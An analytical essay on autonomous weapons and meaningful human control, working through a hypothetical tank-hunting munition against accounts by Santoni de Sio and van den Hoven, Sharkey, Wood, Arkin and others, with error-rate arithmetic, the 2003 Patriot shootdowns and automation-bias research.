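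Even when no AI is involved, an attack can kill civilians without anyone facing criminal charges. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that the crew had not known the building was a hospital. So if an autonomous weapon kills civilians and no one is guilty of a crime, that does not prove that the weapon's autonomy created a gap in responsibility. Autonomous weapons could still make such cases more common, because more of the people involved might not know what would happen.

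Manufacturers could pay instead under strict liability, which requires a company to compensate victims even if it was not careless. But compensation does not condemn a particular person for doing wrong, as criminal punishment does. American victims would also face the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in 1988. It protects a company from many claims about faulty designs if the company built what the government had specified and warned of the dangers it knew about. It does not protect designers who hide a defect, and Sparrow accepts that negligent designers deserve blame.

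### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Armies can usually find somebody to blame, but it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and they relied on a misleading display. The plant's managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers blamed "human error", and that explanation persisted even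 though expert reports gave a more complicated one. Elish sees the same danger for the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors never charged the company.

The officer with the tank-hunting munition could easily end up in this position. Suppose the munition hits a combine harvester because its training pictures included no harvesters. An inquiry can name the officer, who drew the square and gave the order. The people who chose the pictures are in another country and may have left the company. Naming the officer would satisfy a rule that somebody must be accountable, although the officer had no way of knowing about the defect. Elish's cases are civilian, and armies sometimes protect their operators instead of blaming them. Even so, it is much easier to name a responsible person in advance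 than to give that person enough knowledge and influence to deserve the blame.

### Tracking and tracing

The most influential philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of going outdoors may know that they ought to help a person in the street and still be unable to leave the house. Their behaviour does not respond to the reason, which partly excuses them. The paper treats a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and from this derives two conditions for meaningful human control.

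The account's first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The account explains this with "what if" statements borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick: if there were children at the target, the system would detect them; if there were none, it would not report any; and if the facts gave people a reason to change the plan, the system's behaviour would change too.

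Meaningful control requires more than correct outputs, because a system can produce them for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but relied on snow, which was in the background of most of its wolf pictures. Similarly, a munition trained on pictures of tanks in mud might hit every tank in its tests and then attack a tractor in a wet field.

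The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where drivers too drunk to control the car are still responsible for a crash because they were sober when they decided to drink.

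Tracing rules out an easily overlooked kind of failure. Programmers may know exactly where a weapon goes wrong but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Everyone has acted in good faith, yet nobody both understands the weapon and expects to answer for it. This responsibility gap is more ordinary than Sparrow's, and the harvester case is an example of it.

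In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that robots that start attacks without supervision in unstructured surroundings would fail the tracking condition, but they did not require a person to decide shortly before each attack. People can also meet the condition by simplifying a machine's surroundings, as a city does when it gives self-driving cars a separate lane. An empty desert similarly simplifies the surroundings of the tank-hunting munition, which cannot recognise a clinic but will not hit one where there are none. The desert does not help the munition recognise a tank crew that is trying to surrender.

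On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a crime has meaningful control of it, because the weapon is doing what the commander wants. They accept this consequence, though it may seem odd, and say that control is necessary for good conduct but does not guarantee it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds the account ambiguous, because the reasons to be tracked could be those that actually move people or those that ought to move them. Veluwenkamp argues for the second reading. It avoids the conclusion that an atrocity can be under meaningful control, but it also puts the criminal's weapon outside meaningful control, although nobody doubts who is to blame.

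### How closely a person must supervise

Tracking and tracing leave open how much a person must do during an attack. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, gives a much more definite answer. Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, and sorts supervision into five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
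2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal, accepts level 2 if the person really deliberates, and rejects the rest. The argument depends on distinguishing fast, automatic thinking from slower, deliberate thinking. Automatic thinking settles on one interpretation and ignores missing evidence. For example, a man firing a rifle may look like an enemy, although a longer look would show that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Sharkey thinks that asking people to approve or veto a machine's choice encourages automatic thinking, especially when time is short.

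Rejecting level 3 is bold, because many people take human control to mean that a person approves every shot. Rejecting level 4 rules out the Phalanx gun in automatic mode, which hardly anyone wants to ban. Sharkey also requires commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area when an attack begins. Gunners firing over a hill rarely have that, so the standard would also rule out much ordinary artillery fire.

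The tank-hunting munition is at level 5 on Sharkey's scale. With live video and an abort button it would move to level 4, and if the officer had to approve each dive, to level 3. Sharkey considers all three levels unacceptable. To reach a level he accepts, the officer would have to choose the tank, and the munition would then be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini use nearly the same levels of supervision but don't apply one level to every weapon. They argue that people must be able to prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, remain close enough to the decision for criminal law to apply to them, and ensure that a moral agent decides whether someone dies. The level of supervision needed to fulfill these functions depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works.

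Amoroso and Tamburrini express the result as "if–then" rules. If a weapon only defends against missiles and works in predictable surroundings, human supervision with a veto is enough, so Phalanx is acceptable. By default, a person must choose the targets, as in Sharkey's levels 1 and 2, unless states have agreed on an exception for that weapon and use. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm counts in favour of closer control. In a desert or on the high seas, with no civilians around, an exception might let a machine select a crewed vehicle if a person approved the attack, since that person could check whether the crew was surrendering.

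Amoroso and Tamburrini do not allow level 5 unless the time and area are so narrow that people can reliably trace each targeting decision to a person. A 10 km square and 30 minutes are probably not narrow enough, judging by their treatment of the British Brimstone missile, which can search for vehicles inside a box its operator has marked out. They call Brimstone a borderline case but decline to make it an exception, because the missile, not the user, picks the vehicle. The Royal Air Force found that this mode did not fit its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 it asked for a version that let crews pick the target with a laser. Brimstone cannot loiter, so a crew would waste it by firing without good reason to expect a target. The tank-hunting munition can wait for a target to appear, so the case for allowing it is weaker.

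This scheme is more workable than Sharkey's because it can distinguish a ship's gun from a weapon that hunts vehicles. Its weakness is political, since every exception needs international agreement, which would be hard to get under the consensus rule in Geneva even for a harmless weapon.

### Control before launch, and in the operator's head

Other accounts focus less on the moment of attack and more on earlier decisions. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, the lawyer Lena Trabucco imagines a drone that finds enemy soldiers in a vehicle and predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. It asks its operator for permission to fire, but the operator is still thinking when it fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The public debate is about whether the operator had control, but Trabucco thinks people should also ask about the designers who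 built the drone and the planner who let it strike by itself in remote areas.

Trabucco develops the idea in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. Developers choose the training data and design the displays. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and where, for how long and against what. Operators guide, watch and stop it, but in some ways they have the least control. Even the wording on a screen matters, since an operator who reads that a target is 95% likely to be an enemy may react differently from one who reads that there is a 5% chance it is not.

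For the tank-hunting munition, control would include choosing the pictures of tanks, testing the munition in snow, deciding which theatre to send it to, and drawing the square. This is a realistic description of how weapons work, and it gives less reason to make the officer a crumple zone. But Trabucco does not say how much control is enough. If twenty people each have a little control, none of them may have enough, which is what the tracing condition is meant to prevent.

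Trabucco also says that accountability is separate from control, because it comes after the attack and has no effect on how the machine behaves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, with some reason, since people who expect to be held accountable for a weapon are more likely to find out beforehand what it gets wrong.

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, links the parts more tightly. Awareness of the weapon and the surroundings helps people choose a suitable weapon and limit where and when it operates. Awareness and those limits let them predict what the weapon will do, and all of this supports accountability, so one failure leads to the next. If nobody tells the officer that the munition confuses tanks with harvesters, the officer cannot choose a sensible square, predict the result, or fairly take all the blame.

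In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) focuses instead on the user's state of mind. He argues that "meaningful" has become too vague to be useful and is too passive, since an army can have a chain of command and an off switch that nobody intends to use. He proposes "mindful" human control, under which the user is present, undistracted and aware of their own biases, tiredness and ignorance. Designers could help by building interfaces that require some thought. For example, an interface might reject an approval until the user had checked another source for civilians near the target.

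He concedes that it may be too late to change the diplomats' vocabulary, and suggests that investigators could use mindfulness to judge the user's conduct after an incident. They would consider whether the user was attentive, and whether they trusted the AI uncritically or dismissed it blindly. This would identify failures that the other accounts can miss, in which a well-trained person with a good display stops paying attention. It would also direct the investigation at the operator, which is what Elish warned about, even though tired operators are often tired because of a roster somebody else wrote.

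Mindfulness is also hard to apply to a weapon that its user cannot follow. The officer can think carefully before launching the munition, but cannot follow what it does once it is out of radio contact. Holland Michel also says that nobody can rush a mindful act, which is a problem for a ship's crew with only seconds to stop a missile.

### From conditions to tests

Philosophers' conditions are of little use to an engineer until someone can check whether a machine meets them. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group centred on Delft University of Technology, proposed four properties in 2023 that put tracking and tracing into practice for AI systems in general:

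- The designers state the conditions in which it is morally acceptable for the system to operate, and it stays within them.
- People and machine have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities.
- People's responsibility matches their power and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect what the machine does to people who know that they are responsible for it.

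The first of these resembles Directive 3000.09's duty to keep a weapon within its intended time and area, but is broader. The designers would have to make the munition able to stay inside a square and also declare it unfit for farmland.

Testers could check tracking by building pairs of scenes that differ in one important fact. The first scene might show a tank alone, and the second a tank beside an ambulance or a harvester of similar size in place of the tank. The munition would pass only if it attacked in the first scene and held off in the second. To check tracing, testers could show trained officers a range of situations and ask what the munition would do in each. Officers who often guessed wrong would not understand the weapon well enough, even if the paperwork clearly made them responsible for it.

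Such tests would produce numbers, but someone would still have to decide what number is good enough. Deciding how often a munition may mistake a harvester for a tank, for example, means deciding how much risk farmers should bear. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that people may need to set a "reasonable threshold" for each purpose. Neither the Defense Science Board nor the directive specified one.

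### The verdicts on the tank-hunting munition

The accounts differ most clearly when the officer's situation changes. In the desert case below, the square contains no civilians and jamming has cut the radio link. In the farmland case, villages are nearby, but the officer has live video and time to call off the dive.

| Account | Desert, no radio link | Farmland, video and abort button |
|---|---|---|
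| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Could pass if the officer understands the munition, though a surrendering crew is a problem | Fails unless the officer reliably notices what the munition misses |
| Sharkey | Fails (level 5) | Fails (level 4) |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails, but might pass with a working link, human approval and an agreed exception | Fails, because a veto is enough only for defence against objects |
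| Just Security | Could pass if developers and commanders did their parts well | Depends more on the choice of area than on the button |
| Holland Michel | Doubtful, since nobody can pay attention after launch | Could pass if the officer is attentive and checks for civilians |

Some of these verdicts are inferences, because not every account gives a rule precise enough to settle the case. Still, they show that supporters of meaningful human control can disagree about whether a particular launch has it. On Holland Michel's account, the video link makes the farmland case the better of the two, but on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, the empty desert may matter more than the link. If a treaty required meaningful human control without choosing between these accounts, the officer would have to guess whether a launch complied.

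### A ban in disguise?

Wood (2026), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, objects that some readings of the standard cannot serve as conditions for using autonomous weapons, because no autonomous weapon could meet them. If people must directly control each "individual attack", as some campaigners have demanded, then any weapon that selects its own targets, including a missile defence system, fails by definition. Wood calls this a ban in disguise. Human Rights Watch made the link to a ban openly in 2016, writing that only a ban could guarantee such control.

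Wood has a similar complaint about tracking. If he sets his office thermostat to 72°F and a visiting colleague needs a warmer room, the thermostat will not respond to that need. It is still under his control, and the failure to adjust it is his. Likewise, no rule of international law requires a weapon to respond to moral reasons, because that is people's responsibility under the law.

Wood locates control in the rules that people set before launch. His main example, which resembles the tank-hunting munition, is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration and cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A competent officer would keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night when civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. If it hit a bulldozer anyway, Wood would say that the officer had control, just as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building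 controls the grenade without knowing everyone inside. He assumes that armies act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. By this standard, the munition is under control in the desert. Launching it over farmland could be wrong even if it is under control there.

Wood is right about control over individual attacks, at least if that means a person acting at the moment each target is hit. His criticism of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven is less fair. They apply tracking to the people, the machine and its surroundings taken together, and they explicitly allow control at a distance. Launching at night, when no bulldozers are around, looks like a way of meeting their condition rather than a counterexample to it.

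Wood's own account may also set too low a standard. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it with gross negligence. Elsewhere he requires users to be able to foresee reasonably well what a weapon will do, which is hard to reconcile with the blind shot. If the shot counts as controlled, then control does not separate careful use from reckless use, and that task falls entirely to the existing rules on distinction and precautions. This position is coherent and close to the American one in Geneva, but treaty supporters want a standard that would stop an officer from launching the munition over a busy town, which control in Wood's sense would not do.

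The objection is stronger against the view that keeping a person in the loop is enough. Wood distinguishes weapons that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand over their will, and his main example of such a system is decision-support software. An officer who has studied the square, set the limits and launched the munition has made a decision, but an analyst who accepts whatever target the software recommends may hardly have made one, even though no weapon fires without the analyst's approval. Sharkey, who would forbid the munition, distrusts that kind of approval for much the same reason.

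## The case for judging weapons by their results

Some people who study autonomous weapons think human control has no value of its own. They would let either a person or a machine choose the target, depending on which would cause fewer wrongful deaths in that situation. On this view, an officer's understanding and attention matter only because they affect what the weapon hits.

### Arkin's argument from human failings

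The best-known version of this argument comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He argues that robots only have to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, and he is convinced that they eventually can, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly in war.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked noncombatants or damaged Iraqi property. About 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Asked whether they would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, 60% of marines and 45% of soldiers did not say that they would. Very angry troops were nearly twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat noncombatants. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic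 to expect ordinary people to obey the law under such strain, even after training.

A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the situation is unclear, and a commander can sacrifice it. It feels no fear or anger. It could carry better sensors than human eyes and combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. In a mixed unit, it could also record violations by either side. It could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin's example is the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Crew members had reported the aircraft descending towards them, although the ship's system showed it climbing.

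The survey is a poor baseline for most autonomous weapons because it covers how troops treated people they met on the ground, not how often they attacked the wrong target. The tank-hunting munition would mostly replace gunners and pilots, whose worst errors often have little to do with rage. The crew that destroyed the Kunduz hospital misidentified the building, and a calmer crew could have made the same mistake.

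Most of Arkin's advantages don't require a machine to select targets. A remotely controlled robot also has nobody aboard to protect, and software can warn a person about contradictory evidence and leave the decision to them. Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for this arrangement from experience. In Afghanistan in 2009, he led a platoon of US Army Rangers that had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to approaching enemy fighters, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software might have caught the error, but he would not let a machine decide in close combat, where soldiers have to infer what people intend.

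A lack of emotion can also make atrocities easier. Arkin lists revenge, greed and genocidal hatred among the reasons people kill civilians, and notes that AI lacks these motives. But a commander who wants a massacre only needs machines that attack the targets he describes, whereas human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire. Arkin cites a study of the Second World War in which only 15% of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions, a figure that historians dispute.

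Arkin acknowledges that the technology is not ready. The unsolved problems he lists include telling combatants from civilians, turning the law into something a machine can apply in real time, and making clear who is responsible. In IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he writes that such robots are not a short-term goal. He argues for research, and for using the weapons only after that research has succeeded. He advises campaigners to seek a moratorium instead of a ban, and would not oppose removing the weapons if international society chose to.

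### Anderson and Waxman's alternative to a ban

In 2013 two law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, proposed a policy based on a similar view in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The law forbids a weapon outright if nobody can aim it at a specific target, or if it inherently causes unnecessary suffering. Letting a machine select targets does not by itself give a weapon either of these defects. Whether a particular use is lawful depends on what the weapon can do and where it is used, so lawyers might approve it for hunting submarines but reject it for fighting in a town.

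Proponents accept that engineers are a long way from building a machine that can weigh civilian harm against military advantage in a crowded place. Early weapons could instead follow fixed rules, such as holding fire or asking an operator whenever they detect a person within a set distance of the target. The tank-hunting munition could use such a rule, but its camera would not detect patients inside a clinic.

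Anderson and Waxman oppose a ban partly because weapons become autonomous gradually. A scout robot first points out threats for a soldier to shoot. A later version fires unless the soldier vetoes it, and the next asks permission only when it expects civilian harm above some limit. Anderson and Waxman doubt that states could agree on the step at which a weapon should be prohibited. They also think a ban would sacrifice any lives that better weapons might save, and in The New Republic's *Armed Robots* they call it morally wrong not to try to save them. Instead of a ban, they would rely on national weapons reviews and standards that states develop together.

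Some critics fear that nobody will answer for a machine's mistakes. Those who favor judging weapons by their results reply that criminal trials are only one way to enforce the law of war, and that a whole side in a conflict can bear responsibility through its planning, rules of engagement and weapons reviews. They would regret losing a real reduction in deaths just to ensure that there was always an individual to punish.

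The humanitarian objection is strongest against the treaty that Human Rights Watch wanted in 2012, which would have banned even development. It is much weaker against the Red Cross's narrower proposal, which already asks for something close to holding fire near people. Drawing a line between weapons is hard but possible, since the Pentagon does it whenever it decides which ones need senior review.

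Their alternative depends on openness, so they urged the US government to resist its instinct for secrecy and let other states see and discuss its standards. When senior reviewers don't publish their reasons, other governments have little to build shared standards on.

### Speed, jamming, scarce soldiers and rivals

Defence officials add that an army may lose if it insists on human decisions. In March 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that the United States might have 90 seconds to respond to (SecurityWeek, *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*). He said a person might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at. He considered automatic interception low-risk because it would happen in space. He also asked who could object to a laser that shot down drones over a base full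 of sleeping soldiers.

Hardly anyone does. The Red Cross would allow it, and the 2023 directive exempts such a laser from senior review if an operator supervises it. A space-based interceptor that protects a whole country fits the exemption less well, which gives Michael some reason to want new rules. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he told a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that policy must account for different levels of risk. But the argument from speed is much weaker for the tank-hunting munition, which has half an hour. A tank may be exposed for only a minute, but if an officer hesitates, the usual result is a missed opportunity rather than the loss of a base.

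Officials also use "speed" to mean how fast the military adopts technology. In an AI strategy for the Department of War, signed on 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and he wanted new commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. This should concern anyone who judges weapons by their results, because testing is how people learn what results to expect.

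Jamming is a stronger argument for autonomy in offensive weapons. Anderson and Waxman foresaw that an army might respond to it by cutting the radio link and letting the machine carry on alone. In Ukraine, both sides now use electronic warfare against drones (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026, *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*). The usual response still leaves target selection to people. They fly the drones, and neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch, according to *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026). Another response is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which gives the enemy no signal to jam. The share of these drones among those used by Ukraine's National Guard has risen from about a fifth to 70%, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). A cable limits a drone's range, so it would not help against a target hundreds of kilometres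 away.

Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Machines increasingly hold its front line, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, and each machine that replaces a soldier may save that soldier's life. A fair count of results has to include those lives. If every drone needs its own pilot, the army will be short of pilots instead, so software that lets one person run many drones becomes very valuable. Even so, the Ukrainian defence ministry's rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Ukraine evidently sees some military or political value in keeping that check, at least on paper, even while it is fighting for survival.

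Rivals may not accept this limit. Anderson and Waxman expected someone to sell a weapon that shoots at whatever is firing and cannot detect civilians, because an unlawful autonomous weapon is much easier to build than a lawful one. They proposed building fast defences against it, and thought the United States would not field such a weapon itself. Careless opponents are therefore a good reason to build counter-drone guns, but a weaker reason to relax the standards for weapons that search for people or vehicles.

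Removing people from the decision to fire might also deter a rival. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells Horowitz's alternative version of the Cuban missile crisis, in which American ships automatically fire on any Soviet vessel that crosses the blockade line. If Moscow believed this, its captains might turn back. But Washington would struggle to prove that it had given up the choice, and if Moscow thought it was bluffing and sent ships across the line, the automatic fire could start a war.

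### How a more accurate weapon can kill more civilians

A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer deaths. As a first approximation, the civilian deaths to expect from mistaken attacks are

number of attacks × error rate × deaths per error.

The error rate here is the share of attacks that hit something civilian instead of a tank. In an example with invented numbers, crews who pick their own targets make a mistake in one attack out of ten, and each mistake kills three people.

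| Case | Attacks | Error rate | Deaths per error | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crews select the targets | 100 | 10% | 3 | 30 |
| Munition selects, same number of attacks | 100 | 4% | 3 | 12 |
| Munition selects, four times as many attacks | 400 | 4% | 3 | 48 |
| As above, with a smaller warhead | 400 | 4% | 1.5 | 24 |
| Full-size warhead, enemy uses disguises | 400 | 12% | 3 | 144 |

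With the same warhead, the munition does less total harm only if the army makes fewer than 250 attacks. The calculation leaves out bystanders who die when a munition hits a real tank, and those deaths would also rise with the number of attacks.

Autonomous weapons could lead to more attacks. A munition that needs no pilot is cheaper to use, and software finds more targets. The Lowy Institute credits the Maven system with making targeting decisions ten times faster. Senator Joni Ernst pointed out at the May hearing that the Pentagon was asking for $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group, up from $225 million the year before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that governments may also start more wars if fewer of their own soldiers will die. Anderson and Waxman object that withholding safer weapons to discourage leaders from fighting treats soldiers and civilians as hostages, and that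 politics and diplomacy affect the amount of war far more than any weapon does.

A defender of the munition can also dispute the measure. In the first row, the crews destroy 90 tanks and kill one civilian for every three tanks. In the third, the munitions destroy 384 and kill one civilian for every eight. The higher civilian death toll may be worth accepting if the extra tanks would otherwise have shelled a town, or if destroying them ends the war a month earlier, but not if the army attacks them only because it has munitions to spare. Judging this requires knowing why commanders order the additional attacks, which the error rate doesn't show.

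### What error rate, compared with whom?

If testers run *n* independent trials of the munition without a mistake, they can be 95% confident that its true error rate per attack is below roughly 3/*n*. They would need about 75 perfect trials to show a rate below 4%, 300 for 1%, and 3,000 for 0.1%. A few mistakes would raise the number of trials needed.

The rate also depends on where the officer draws the square. If the munition mistakes one tractor in a hundred for a tank, and the mistakes are independent, then in a square with 50 tractors and no tanks it has about a 40% chance of attacking a tractor before it has passed them all. It would never make this mistake in an empty desert. The officer would therefore learn very little from an approval based on a single average, and Anderson and Waxman rightly expect the required level of confidence to vary with the mission.

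Published success rates often leave out how often a weapon hits the wrong thing. UNITED24 Media gives a figure of up to 95% for Ukrainian interceptor drones with AI assistance, but this counts only how often the drones stop their targets.

The result could depend on which humans the weapon is compared with. Arkin's frightened infantry are easier to beat than a rested crew with time to look. Ramos's proposal suggests a harder comparison, with a person whose software points out contradictions. If jamming has cut every radio link, though, the army's alternative may be an artillery barrage or no attack. The fairest test would show the crew and the munition the same scenes, include many in which the right choice is not to fire, and compare the munition with whatever the army would use in its place.

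Those scenes should include an enemy who tries to cause mistakes. Ramos emphasises that opponents on the ground deliberately blend into their surroundings. If they disguise tanks as farm vehicles, the munition will start to overlook them, and its developers may let it attack targets that match a tank less closely. That would be a sensible response, but the munition would then attack more tractors as well as more tanks, and the error rate from the original test would no longer apply. Battlefield technology in Ukraine changes every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, so the results of a year-long test could be out of date by the time it ends.

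Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also objected on grounds of reliability. WBUR (2026) quoted him in March as saying that current AI systems were "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. That is a judgment about results, and it might no longer hold if models improve. It applies more to general AI systems than to a narrow program that recognises tanks. His second worry, that a large army of drones could act without any human soldiers to make decisions, would remain even if the drones rarely made mistakes.

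### When every copy makes the same mistake

An average error rate doesn't show how the mistakes are spread. Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions in a day and each has a 1% chance of hitting something civilian. If the errors are independent, the army should expect about ten, and will hardly ever see more than 20. But suppose all 1,000 run the same software, which works perfectly except in one kind of light that occurs on 1% of days, when it always fails. The average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 1,000.

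Real munitions would fall somewhere between these extremes, because they would not all meet the same scene at once. But copies of the same munition share their training pictures, their target description and often their latest update, so a bad description can misdirect a whole batch. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that developers had trained a group of Russian drones to attack fuel canisters, and that one of them killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

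A related concern is that a force using one language model for all its military planning would probably adopt that model's tolerance for civilian harm everywhere at once. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) compares how much expected civilian harm three models accepted in simulated conflicts. The level depended mainly on the model, and the region of the conflict made little difference. LLaMA-3.1 accepted the most harm and Gemini 2.5 generally the least. These are older chatbots in a simulation, not the vision software of a munition.

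People also fail together. Ramos's intercepts, snipers and machine gunners all supported the same wrong conclusion, and a bad map can mislead every crew that uses it. Machines are easier to correct afterwards, since engineers can fix every copy with one update, whereas retraining thousands of soldiers takes months. The danger is that many weapons could repeat an error before anyone notices it. A commander could reduce this risk by launching a few munitions first, checking what they hit, and using different software in different units. These precautions would all reduce the speed that makes the weapons attractive.

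### What better results cannot settle

Anderson and Waxman admit that they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks it is simply wrong for a machine to decide to kill. They expect the intuition to fade as people come to trust self-driving cars and surgical robots with their lives. The comparison helps them only partly, because the dignity argument is against a weapon killing the soldier it selected, which is the weapon's task, whereas a car that kills a pedestrian has failed at its task.

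That difference also limits what a lower error rate can achieve. It mainly benefits civilians, while the person an accurate weapon selects is a lawful target and is still killed. Sparrow returned to the issue in *Robots and Respect*, looking for an objection that would hold even if the machines performed well. He concluded that the grounds for calling these weapons evil in themselves are weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to support a prohibition.

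People who judge weapons by results usually consider other things too. Arkin, like Anderson and Waxman, judges a weapon by whether its use complies with the law of war, which forbids killing prisoners even when guarding them would lead to more deaths. A weapon could pass that test in every attack and still leave more civilians dead than the crews it replaced, as in the third row of the table. Someone who cares only about lawful conduct could accept that weapon, but someone who cares only about the death toll would have to reject it unless the extra attacks prevented even more deaths.

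Treaty supporters would find it hardest to argue against a weapon that selected people as targets but reliably killed far fewer civilians than human soldiers do, even under jamming, in real towns and over a whole war. Banning it would mean more civilian deaths, and supporters would have to explain why sparing lawful combatants a death chosen by a machine justified those deaths. Nobody has shown that such a weapon exists. The tank-hunting munition is a more ordinary case, because the Red Cross would already allow it within limits, and the remaining dispute is mostly about how often it would hit a civilian vehicle such as a tractor.

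## Can people supervise machines that act faster than they do?

Nearly every position described so far relies on a person noticing a machine's mistake in time to stop it. Accidents, experiments and two recent wars provide some evidence of how well people do this.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that detects incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and shoots them down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen. Fox News reported that another battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter a day or so later, and that the pilot bombed the radar in response. On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

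The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed what had gone wrong. Patriot had classified one of the lost aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The electronic system that should have identified them as friendly "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot units also exchanged little information with other American radars, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators "to trust the system's software".

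The board lacked the data to establish exact causes, so the three deaths are not a clear example of people trusting software too much. A crew that doubted the classification would have had little else to consult in the time available.

The automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. Software that identifies almost every aircraft correctly can therefore still be wrong about many of the targets it selects, and operators who have learned that it is almost always right are badly prepared for those errors.

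The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success", since it stopped at least eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. To prevent more friendly fire, the board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, a precaution that depends less on a Patriot crew's attention.

### What experiments show about automation bias

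Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that announced when something needed attention. When it failed to announce a problem, these students noticed about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students facing the same problems without the computer. When it gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though working gauges in front of them contradicted it.

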